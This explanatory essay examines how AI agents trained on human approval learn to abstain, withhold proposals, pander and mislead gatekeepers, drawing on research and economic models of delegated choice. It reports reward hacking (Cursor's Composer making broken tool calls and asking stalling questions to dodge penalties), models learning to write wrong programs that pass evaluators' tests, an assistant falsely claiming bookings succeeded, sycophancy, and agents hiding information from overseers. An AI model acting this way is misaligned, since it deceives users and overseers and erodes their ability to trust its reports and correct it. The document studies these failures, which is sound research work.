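Even with a total as the reward, training may not produce the threshold that the formula predicts. Zhang and colleagues trained five versions of TruthRL, the method that teaches a model to abstain, each with a different reward for abstaining. A correct answer always earned 1 and a wrong one −1. With abstention rewards of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0, the model should in theory abstain when its chance of being right is below 0%, 5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%, respectively. In practice, the model answered nearly every question at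 −1 but far fewer at −0.9. The other three settings gave results similar to one another. A developer who rewards abstaining only slightly more than a wrong answer may therefore get far more abstention than intended.

*KARL* (2026) explains how this can happen. The training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the best ones. Early in training, the attempts at a hard question often include wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. Abstentions earn more reward than wrong answers, so the model falls into an "abstention trap" before it has learned to answer. Once every attempt is an abstention, they all earn the same reward, so training has no better attempt to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives both the trap and the vanishing training signal mathematically. These results concern factual questions, but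 an agent trained on approvals could fall into the same trap on difficult incidents, where most of its early proposals would be bad.

### How Composer learned to avoid edits

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor trains it partly on how users respond, and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, this training made its edits stay in users' code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups from users by 3.13%. But *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) also describes two ways Composer learned to avoid being penalized.

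One involved broken tool calls. Composer acts by calling tools, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, and Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

The other involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate, but it has not published the new formula.

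The incentive was the same as in Tab's reward. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 20% chance of being good then earns −0.6 on average, so asking a question is the better choice. Cursor deliberately gave silence a reward of zero in Tab to spare users bad suggestions, but it unintentionally let Composer avoid editing without penalty by asking questions. The problem showed up in the editing rate because that rate measures coverage. The acceptance rate for Composer's edits might well have improved, since the riskiest edits were disappearing.

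This was reward hacking, and it didn't require any intention to deceive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines reward hacking only by what optimization produces. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick with broken calls and used it "deliberately", but ordinary training could produce the same behavior without a plan.

Suppose a model accidentally emits a broken call in 2% of its attempts, and training discards those attempts. On a hard task, most valid attempts fail, and training makes them less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, some of the probability that the failed attempts lose goes to broken calls, which training doesn't directly make less likely. On easy tasks, valid attempts succeed and become more likely, so broken calls become rarer. After many updates, the model breaks its calls mainly on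 tasks it would have failed. Repeated training on data that leaves out the broken calls is enough to produce this pattern, even though it looks like a strategy.

Other gaps of this kind are easy to create. Some developers discard training attempts that exceed the length limit. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites a team that found this made outputs grow too quickly. Cursor kept such attempts in its training because discarding them showed no benefit in small tests. It also watches for unexpected behavior during training, such as when the model began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and adds rewards or penalties as needed.

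Fixing one problem can expose another. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a model that answered biomedical questions and earned reward when an automated checker found its claims supported. The average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130, because an answer with fewer claims gives the checker less to contradict. A penalty for short answers raised the average to 216, but the model then stopped searching for evidence in 98% of cases. A bonus for searching got the model to search again, but answers shrank to 141 characters.

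### Charging for missed proposals

The obvious repair is to make silence cost something. Let *m* be a penalty for withholding a proposal that the gatekeeper would have accepted. Silence then earns −*mp* on average, so the agent should submit if *rp* − *c*(1 − *p*) is above −*mp*, which means

*p* > *c* ÷ (*r* + *c* + *m*)

With Tab's numbers and a penalty of 0.5, the threshold falls from 25% to about 17%. If *r* and *c* are both 1, any *m* above 4/3 brings the threshold below 30%, so the agent submits its warning about the backups. Too large a penalty causes the opposite problem. With *m* = 4, Tab's threshold would be 5%, and users would see many suggestions that they nearly always reject.

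This penalty still treats the gatekeeper's approval as the test of a good proposal, so if an administrator would wrongly reject a sound warning, withholding it costs the agent nothing. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, separate the chance that a user needs help from the chance that the user accepts it. Their agent offers help if the chance of acceptance is at least

*C*<sub>FA</sub> ÷ (*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *p*<sub>need</sub> × *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

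where *C*<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of failing to help. If missing a need is three times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 27% when need is 90% likely and 77% when it is only 10% likely.

The rule works only as well as the estimate of need. When Fu and colleagues tested thresholds without retraining the model, using poorly calibrated estimates, a fixed threshold of 50% caught 92% of the cases that called for help. The threshold that varied with need caught 72% and raised slightly more false alarms. Their full system, which also retrained the model, caught 99% with fewer false alarms than either. A panel of language models made most of the judgments about when a user needed help, and it agreed with people 89% of the time on a sample.

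In a quiz, *m* is easy to set because the developer knows the right answers. *TIAR* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining based on how often the model gets a question right when it tries, so that the reward reflects the loss avoided and the gain missed. For an agent at work, the developer rarely has an answer key. The developer can learn about *r* and *c* from how people respond to proposals, but gets no response to proposals the agent withholds. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) reviews research on agents that offer unrequested help and says a central next step is to measure the value of stepping in compared with staying silent. Most of the evidence so far comes from constructed examples, replayed data and short simulations.

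Mozannar and colleagues ran into a related difficulty. Ideally, they would show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance was above

(checking time + waiting time) ÷ (time to write the code after a rejection − time to edit an accepted suggestion)

If checking a suggestion takes 5 seconds, editing it takes 20, writing the code takes 60 and there is no wait, the threshold is a 12.5% chance of acceptance. But the researchers' best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time, and the other times were even harder to predict. So they used the chance of acceptance instead, which they could estimate from the log.

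Some missed proposals leave evidence, but the harm from the most serious ones can be the hardest to estimate. If an administrator moves a database to a larger machine the day after the agent decided against suggesting it, the developer can count that as a miss. If the agent withholds its warning about the backups, however, nobody may notice until the company needs to restore them.

### Why GitHub stopped relying on acceptance

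GitHub originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. In October 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* explained that focusing heavily on this rate could favor many short, simple suggestions, which developers had said did not meet their needs.

An earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues pointed to the same risk. They trained a model to predict acceptance, gave it correct solutions to 164 programming problems, and used it to choose how much of each solution to show. When the programmer had already written at least one line, the model's top choice ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token (a word or part of one). A short fragment is less likely to contain something the programmer dislikes. However, the model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short.

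GitHub kept the acceptance rate but also began to optimize for other measures, including the number of suggested characters that programmers accept and keep. If GitHub counts these characters as a total, withholding a useful suggestion lowers that total but can raise the acceptance rate. The new model improved the character measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

Reward hacking continued under the broader set of goals. An early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overly long completions padded with comments, so GitHub had to penalize unnecessary commentary. GitHub now also tracks how often Copilot shows a completion, which would help it detect a model that raises its acceptance rate by showing fewer completions.

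### When an agent should ask

Most models, unlike Composer, ask too few questions, so a developer who responded to Composer's behavior by penalizing every question could make the more common fault worse. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark on which ten language models asked for clarification too rarely and did worse as conversations grew longer. In another benchmark, agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them.

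*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general form of the textbook rule, under which an agent should ask only if the answer is likely to improve its decision by enough to outweigh the burden of asking. If an agent is 60% sure of its diagnosis, a question that would settle the diagnosis is worth 4 when the right fix is worth 10, but only 0.4 when the right fix is worth 1. The agent is equally unsure in both cases, so a fixed confidence threshold works badly when stakes vary.

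Dong and colleagues tested this rule on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, but in one set of tests it did worse than simpler rules when the penalty for asking was highest. Under this rule, a question that only postpones a risky edit has no value, because the answer would not change what the agent does.

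Training can reward useful questions directly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) scores each question by how much the user's reply raises the likelihood of the correct answer, so a question asked only to stall should earn little. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards questions for how much the reply changes the agent's next action, but warns that an agent could ask something broad like "Could you tell me more?" and get a long reply that changes its behavior without supplying the missing fact. To check for this, the study separates broad questions from those about a specific detail, such as an order number.

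How many questions an agent should ask also depends on what other work it has. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search records for a missing fact, ask a person for it, or get on with other parts of the task. An agent with nothing else to do may be better off searching first, but one with other work can ask at once and keep working while it waits. In one of their examples, adding one unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer a question from 50% to 75%, though the agent behaves optimally in both cases. They assume that people's answers are always correct, but their warning against judging agents solely by how rarely they ask applies more widely.

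Tests can check for both faults at once. *AgentAbstain* pairs each situation in which an agent should hold back or ask with a similar one in which it should act. An agent that had learned to ask whenever a task looked risky would do well on the cases that call for a question and badly on the matching cases that call for action. Cursor tests how Composer 2 handles ambiguous requests and, separately, whether it leaves the code alone when a user only wants a question answered.

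## When the filter selects for what reviewers like

An agent can submit many proposals and still choose the wrong ones. The server agent's 1,000 candidates include 600 routine fixes worth 1 unit each, 300 contentious fixes worth 4 each and 100 warnings worth 10 each. If the agent has to submit 600 candidates and picks the most valuable, it submits all the warnings, all the contentious fixes and 200 routine fixes. These are worth 2,400 units, but the administrator approves only about 68% of them. If the agent instead picks the candidates most likely to be approved, it submits the 600 routine fixes, which are worth 600 units, and the administrator approves 98% of them. Coverage is 60% either way, so measuring it would not reveal the difference.

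Choosing proposals because the gatekeeper will like them is a form of sycophancy, which economists call pandering. An agent can do this without holding back too many proposals, and vice versa.

### Misleading someone with true proposals

A sycophantic filter can mislead reviewers by leaving things out, without flattery or false statements. Suppose half of a company's slowdowns come from heavy traffic and half from memory leaks. The agent diagnoses each one correctly but submits only the traffic cases, because its administrator dislikes hearing about leaks.

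The administrator can still end up badly wrong. Say they start undecided between two theories, that traffic causes 90% of slowdowns and that it causes 50%. A traffic case is 1.8 times as likely under the 90% theory (0.9 ÷ 0.5), so five in a row raise the administrator's confidence in that false theory from 50% to 95%. If one of the five had been a leak, their confidence would have risen to only 68%. The administrator's reasoning is sound, except that they mistake the agent's selection for a fair sample.

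Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this mechanism on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that fit the rule. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which also fits their guess and so doesn't help them find the mistake.

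When the chatbot chose sequences without special instructions, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. When it showed random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. Instructing the chatbot to confirm people's guesses gave results similar to its default behavior. The gap between the default and random conditions is large, though the task was short and abstract and this comparison was exploratory.

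*Paltering* is using true statements to mislead, and there is some evidence that training encourages it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer. In a simulated marketplace, paltering rose by 57.8% after RLHF, and evaluators' satisfaction also rose. On a test of political neutrality, paltering rose by only 4.1%.

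### Picking the most appealing of ten

A calculation shows how much value is lost when a filter selects for appeal. Let each candidate proposal's appeal to the gatekeeper be its true value plus an error. The error covers whatever makes the proposal look better or worse than it is, such as a familiar remedy or a hidden drawback. Suppose value and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

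Appeal then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the most appealing of ten candidates scores about 1.54 × √2 = 2.18 on average. Value and error have equal variance, so each accounts for half of that score on average. The chosen proposal is therefore worth about 1.09 on average, compared with 1.54 if the filter had selected for true value.

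| Candidates considered | Appeal of the chosen one | Its true value | Highest value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Selecting for appeal is still far better than choosing at random, which would give an average value of 0. But the choice looks twice as good as it is, and the gap widens as the agent considers more candidates or as judgment becomes less reliable. If the error has a standard deviation of σ, value makes up 1 ÷ (1 + σ²) of the appeal. With σ = 2, the most appealing of ten candidates scores 3.44, of which only 0.69 is value.

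The shape of the error distribution also matters. A distribution with heavier tails than the normal produces very large errors more often, so a candidate with extraordinary appeal probably owes it to error. The Laplace distribution is one example. If the errors follow it, with the same variance as before, the expected value of the chosen candidate never exceeds √2 (about 1.41), no matter how many candidates the agent considers.

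With still heavier tails, considering more candidates eventually does harm. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks in proportion to 1/*x*³. A candidate with a very high appeal *a* then has an expected value of about 4/*a*, which is 0.2 at an appeal of 20 and 0.1 at 40. Errors might behave this way if the gatekeeper badly misjudges a few proposals, such as a change that promises a huge saving but has costs nobody on the team can see.

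*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar selection on real answers. It used *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes *n* answers and a *preference model*, trained largely on human judgments, picks the one it scores highest. For each of 266 common misconceptions, the researchers sampled 4,096 answers from a model they had told to agree with the user. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A selector that always preferred the truth would have done so about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the candidates included a truthful answer but the preference model picked a sycophantic one instead.

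Selecting answers with this preference model still reduced sycophancy overall, as the normal-error calculation would suggest. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues used the preference model to choose among up to 32 answers from a model that hadn't been instructed to agree, and this reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. Their results show that a filter based on human preferences can discard true answers when people find the truth hard to recognize, but it doesn't make every answer worse.

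Claude 2 is long out of date, but newer models can still be sycophantic. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models at different stages of training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so. When the user named an alternative, most of the versions with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. An agent with the same habit might withdraw a sound proposal at a reviewer's first sign of doubt, before anyone had formally rejected it.

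### Training that makes wrong work look right

Selection doesn't change each candidate's error, but training can make the errors larger. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

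| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three setups. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't careless.

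The programming reward helps explain the result. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The model learned to write wrong programs that passed the evaluators' tests. Its code also became harder to read, which left people more dependent on those tests. On the reading task, the model learned to support wrong answers with invented evidence or selective quotations. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the model improved at the task and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

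Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it mentioned the error. After training, the assistant claimed success, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or asked for more details as if nothing had happened. Asking for details resembles how Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits.

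Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to discourage people from booking instead. That change would be hard to notice in an approval record, because a user who gives up on the trip has no failed booking to complain about.

The training also led the model to treat users differently. In therapy-style conversations, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior. The model learned to recognize those users and acted appropriately with nearly everyone else, and its scores on standard sycophancy tests did not change. An agent that knows its administrators could likewise withhold leak reports from one and cost warnings from another, and averages over all administrators might still look normal.

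### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The simulated users in that experiment were designed to be easy to exploit, but a similar problem affected real users in April 2025. OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Among other changes, the update also altered how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift, but OpenAI did not isolate their effect.

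Before release, the update's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well.

That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings the company had just added to the training reward. If training teaches a model to win ratings, good ratings are weak evidence that the model has improved. A company that trains an agent on approvals and then promotes it for its approval rate has the same problem. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking a launch over behavioral concerns even if user trials go well.

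### Evaluators who see only part of the work

A gatekeeper cannot see the proposals that an agent withholds, just as the users with failed bookings could not see the tool call. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what happens when people train an agent with feedback based on a partial view like this.

Let *J* be what the agent's behavior is worth on average and *J*<sub>obs</sub> how good it looks to the evaluator. Let *E*<sup>+</sup> be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates it, and *E*<sup>−</sup> the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then:

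*J*<sub>obs</sub> = *J* + *E*<sup>+</sup> − *E*<sup>−</sup>

Training on the evaluator's feedback maximizes *J*<sub>obs</sub>. Suppose it produces an agent that looks better than the best possible agent but is worth less. Since *J* has fallen and *J*<sub>obs</sub> has risen, either *E*<sup>+</sup> must have risen or *E*<sup>−</sup> must have fallen. Lang and colleagues name both possibilities:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the agent looks better than the best agent and the evaluator overestimates it more.
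- *Overjustification* means that the evaluator underestimates the agent less, but the agent is worth less than the best one.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that at least one of these must occur, assuming that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. In terms of size, the evaluation error must favor the worse agent by at least as much as the true value it loses.

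A proposer can produce deceptive inflation by staying silent. Suppose the best server agent warns its administrator that the backups will not restore. Its month of work is worth 10 units, and the administrator values it correctly. Another agent withholds the warning and does work worth 6, but its administrator assumes the backups are fine and values the month at 12. *E*<sup>+</sup> is 0 for the first agent and 6 for the second, even though every proposal the second agent submitted was accurate.

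Overjustification means wasting effort on looking good. Suppose instead that the best agent fixes faults quickly but explains little, so its administrator values a month of its work at 7 units when it is worth 10. Another agent runs an hour of extra diagnostics before each proposal. Servers stay slow for longer, so its month is worth only 8, but the administrator can follow its reasoning and values the month at 8. *E*<sup>−</sup> falls from 3 to 0, and the administrator rates the second agent higher even though its work is worth less. A filter could cause the same loss by dropping useful fixes whose benefits are hard to demonstrate.

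Whether an agent benefits from silence depends on how the evaluator interprets it. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installing software can hide error messages. Hiding them looks like the best option to the agent if the evaluator takes an empty log as a good sign, but it no longer helps if the evaluator is suspicious enough. If the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, *J*<sub>obs</sub> would equal *J* and the problem would disappear, but no administrator knows an agent that well.

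*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) covers a broader class of behavior. It defines an action as interfering if another action would have given the person more information about the state of the world. Staying silent about the backups meets that definition, whatever the agent's reason.

### Testing the filter itself

Most of these experiments concern how models write answers or talk to users, and none measured which actions an agent submitted to a gatekeeper. A similar effect is likely with proposal filters because approval is the reward in both cases, but its size is unknown. Researchers also measure sycophancy in different ways. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five approaches and criticize the field for not evaluating how people perceive the behavior.

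A direct experiment would start with a fixed set of candidate actions. A gatekeeper would approve or reject each one, and someone with no role in the approval would rate its value. Researchers would then apply several filters to the set, each submitting the same number of actions. One filter might choose at random, another by predicted approval and a third by estimated value. Because the candidates and the number submitted would not change, comparing the approval rates and the value withheld would isolate the effect of the filter. Sharma and colleagues' best-of-n test comes close to this design, but it uses answers instead of actions.

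*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) describes the closest experiment on proposals themselves, which is a simulation. A simulated user prefers one of two goals. The assistant doesn't know which, and it has two proposals to make. Either goal would be valuable to the user, so proposing one immediately is attractive. The assistant can instead start with a small step toward one goal, which the user will probably reject if they prefer the other.

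An assistant that considered only the immediate payoff always proposed a goal, and it reached the preferred one in 55% of runs, little better than chance. An assistant that planned for what it would learn from the user's response always tried the small step first and reached the preferred goal in 81.5% of runs. Planning raised the value of the final result only slightly, from 4.53 to 4.73, because the wrong goal was nearly as good. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in their model, the proposal that reveals most about what a user can evaluate is one the user will probably reject. A filter that removes likely rejections would therefore remove these informative proposals.

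In their larger simulation, however, the user was reluctant to accept changes that were too big to check. The short-sighted assistant kept proposing ambitious changes and succeeded in 21.5% of runs. The one that planned ahead succeeded in 51.5%, largely by making proposals that were easier to evaluate. It therefore makes sense for an assistant to consider what a reviewer can accept, provided that its goal is a better result and not the acceptance itself.

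Filters can also help real people. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about controlling wildfires. When an AI system limited their choice of actions, players did about 30% better than those without it and more than 2% better than the AI agent on its own. The researchers judged the filter by results in the game, so offering popular options would not in itself have improved its rating.

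Companies that filter proposals usually lack such a score. Atlassian, which makes software for programmers, trained a model on more than 53,000 automated code-review comments to predict which ones would lead a programmer to change the code. With this filter, 40% to 45% of the posted comments led to a change, while coverage stayed about the same, so the improvement seems to come from better selection and not just from posting fewer comments. But the measure counts any later change to the line a comment addresses, so a comment about a variable name can count as much as one about a security flaw.

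Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that Cursor's code-review agent, Bugbot, learns from downvotes and replies to its comments, and also from human reviewers' comments about problems it missed. Downvotes can teach it to drop a kind of comment but not to raise a problem it has never mentioned. The human reviewers' comments can teach it to raise new problems because people review the same code themselves. The server agent's administrator has no such independent check unless somebody else happens to test the backups.

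## Proposers who know the gatekeeper's standard

After enough approvals and rejections, an agent can learn what its gatekeeper will accept and submit little else. Economists have long studied this problem in managers, companies and advisers. Their models show how much a gatekeeper can lose and how much of that loss a well-chosen standard can recover. Public records on prosecutors, surgeons and a surveillance court give some evidence of how people behave in a similar position.

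### Rejecting proposals the gatekeeper would like

In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) describe a proposer who knows every available project and a gatekeeper who sees only the one submitted, whose characteristics she can verify. The two have different preferences, so the gatekeeper announces in advance which projects she will accept.

*A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, a note inspired by their work, gives a simple example. Project A is always available and is worth 9 to the proposer and 10 to the gatekeeper. Project B is available 70% of the time and is worth 7 to the proposer and 100 to the gatekeeper. The proposer can stay silent about a project but can't lie about it.

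If the gatekeeper accepts every proposal, the proposer always submits A and she gets 10. If she refuses A, the proposer submits B whenever it can, and she gets 70 on average. By refusing A, she loses 10 when B is unavailable and gains 90 when it is available.

The gatekeeper can do slightly better by always accepting B and accepting A at random, with probability 7/9. Submitting A then earns the proposer 9 × 7/9 = 7 on average, the same as B, so it has no reason to hide B. The table assumes that the proposer submits B when the two are tied.

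| Gatekeeper's rule | What the proposer submits | Approval rate | Gatekeeper's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A or B | Always A | 100% | 10 |
| Accept only B | B if available, otherwise nothing | 100% | 70 |
| Accept B always and A seven times in nine | B if available, otherwise A | 93.3% | 72.3 |

The first two rules both produce a 100% approval rate, although the second is worth seven times as much to the gatekeeper. The best rule has the lowest approval rate, and an agent working under it would miss the Cloud Security Alliance's 95% requirement for promotion.

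In a 2008 version of their paper, Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the proposer sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the gatekeeper should refuse some projects that would benefit her. Suppose she starts by accepting everything that benefits her at all. If she raises her standard slightly, she loses only projects that were worth almost nothing to her, and the proposer sometimes has to switch to a project that is worth much more to her. She should raise the standard most for the projects the proposer likes best, because those are most likely to displace something better for her.

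The original example was company mergers. Suppose one merger would raise profits by 10 and cost consumers 4, while another would raise profits by 6 and benefit consumers by 3. If the regulator approves any merger with a positive total, the company will propose the first, for a total gain of 6. If the regulator approves only mergers that don't hurt consumers, the company will propose the second, for a total gain of 9. But if only the first merger is possible, the stricter test blocks it and the gain of 6 is lost.

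Armstrong and Vickers also find that, under fairly general conditions, the gatekeeper should accept a smaller share of projects when the proposer has more to choose from. An AI agent can easily generate many candidates, so this is a reason to hold it to a higher standard than a person with two or three ideas.

### Pandering without a conflict over projects

A proposer can distort its recommendations even if it ranks the projects exactly as the gatekeeper does. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study a proposer and a gatekeeper who disagree only about whether to do anything at all. The gatekeeper has an outside option, such as leaving a server alone, which is worth something to her but nothing to the proposer. She can't verify what the projects are worth, so she has to interpret the proposer's recommendation.

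In their example, project one is worth either 1 or 7 to both the proposer and the gatekeeper, and project two is worth either 4 or 6. Each value is equally likely, and only the proposer knows the actual values. Project one might be undoing a software release, which either solves the problem or does almost nothing. Project two might be switching to a larger machine, which reliably helps. Suppose the outside option is worth 5.25 to the gatekeeper.

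If the proposer always recommended the better project, it would recommend project one only when it was worth 7, and the gatekeeper would accept. It would recommend project two only when project one was worth 1. Project two would then be worth 4 or 6, an average of 5, so the gatekeeper would refuse it and take her outside option. A proposer that knew this would have no reason to recommend project two.

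Che and colleagues find an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The gatekeeper always accepts project one but accepts project two only a quarter of the time. The proposer recommends the better project except when project one is worth 1 and project two is worth 4. In that case, the proposer recommends project one 40% of the time, even though both sides would be better off with project two. The gatekeeper would prefer her outside option to either project.

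Pandering makes the remaining recommendations of project two more credible. The proposer now recommends project two less often when it is worth only 4, so its average value when recommended rises from 5 to 5.25, just enough for the gatekeeper to consider it. The proposer loses nothing by pandering, since it expects 1 from recommending project one and 4 × 1/4 = 1 from recommending project two.

Project one is *conditionally better-looking* in this example. If *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> are the values of the two projects, the condition is:

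E[*b*<sub>1</sub> | *b*<sub>1</sub> > *b*<sub>2</sub>] > E[*b*<sub>2</sub> | *b*<sub>2</sub> > *b*<sub>1</sub>]

The left and right sides are the average values of projects one and two in the cases where each is the better project, here 7 and 5. Project one's overall average is 4 and project two's is 5, so an agent may pander toward the option that is worse on average. To prove that pandering always goes in this direction, Che and colleagues also assume that a project's expected value never falls when the gatekeeper learns that it beats the other by a wider margin.

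A more demanding gatekeeper gets less honest recommendations. As the outside option's value rises from 5 to 5.5, the proposer panders more often and the gatekeeper's average payoff falls from 6 to 5.5. If the outside option is worth more than 5.5, she ignores the recommendations and takes it.

When the outside option is worth 5.25, the gatekeeper averages 5.7, but she would average 6 if she let the proposer decide. She could average about 6.1 by publicly committing to the same acceptance probabilities, because the proposer could then recommend the better project every time without losing credibility. In Che and colleagues' more general model, commitment usually reduces pandering but doesn't eliminate it.

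The sycophantic models in earlier experiments had learned to please people at the expense of the truth. The proposer here does not want to please anyone, but it still misreports which project is better because it expects the gatekeeper to be skeptical. An agent trained to share its administrator's preferences among repairs could therefore still pander if it gained nothing from leaving the server alone.

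### A threshold that secures half the value

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, asked how much a gatekeeper loses by letting someone else propose a candidate instead of choosing her own favorite from all of them. In their main model, the proposer draws *n* candidates independently from the same distribution and submits one. The gatekeeper sees its value to her and accepts it if that value meets a fixed threshold. They prove that some threshold gives her, on average, at least half the value of her favorite candidate, however different the proposer's preferences are.

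One way to set the threshold, θ, is to use the median value of the best candidate, so that the best of the *n* has a 50% chance of exceeding it. The proof for continuous values starts from the fact that the best candidate's average value is at most θ plus the sum of all the candidates' average excesses over θ. The gatekeeper gets at least half of each part:

- At least one candidate exceeds θ half of the time. The proposer then has something acceptable to submit, and the gatekeeper gets at least θ.
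- When a particular candidate exceeds θ, there is at least a 50% chance that no other candidate does. The proposer then has to submit that one, and the gatekeeper gets all of its excess.

The guarantee rises to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, if a project's value to the proposer is unrelated to its value to the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper can also see how much the proposer likes each project, she can require its favorites to be worth more to her, and the guarantee approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows.

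These guarantees cover the worst case, and a gatekeeper who knows more can often do better. Suppose an agent whose preferences are unrelated to value considers ten candidates, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 100. The best candidate is worth 91 on average. With no threshold, the gatekeeper gets a random candidate, worth 50 on average. With a threshold of 72, she averages 83. With the median threshold of 93.3, she averages only 48, because half the time no candidate qualifies. If the agent knows the threshold and submits only candidates that meet it, its approval rate is 100% in all three cases.

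To set the threshold, the gatekeeper needs to know the distribution of values and how many candidates the proposer considered, but not the proposer's preferences. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing how hard the proposer searched may therefore matter more than knowing how much it likes the result. If the agent in the example had considered only two candidates instead of ten, the threshold of 93.3 would give the gatekeeper 12.5 on average, while the better of the two candidates would be worth 67 on average.

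### Asking for more than one proposal

A gatekeeper who knows nothing about the distribution can still limit her losses by asking for several proposals. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, Guo and Shmaya (2023) define *regret* as the value of the best available project minus the average value the gatekeeper gets. They look for the rule that minimizes regret in the worst case.

In their basic example, the proposer's favorite project is worth 1 to it and 1/2 to the gatekeeper. A second project, which may not be available, is worth 0 to the proposer and 1 to the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper always accepts the favorite, the proposer hides the second project when it is available, and her regret is 1/2. If she always rejects the favorite, her regret is 1/2 whenever it is the only project available.

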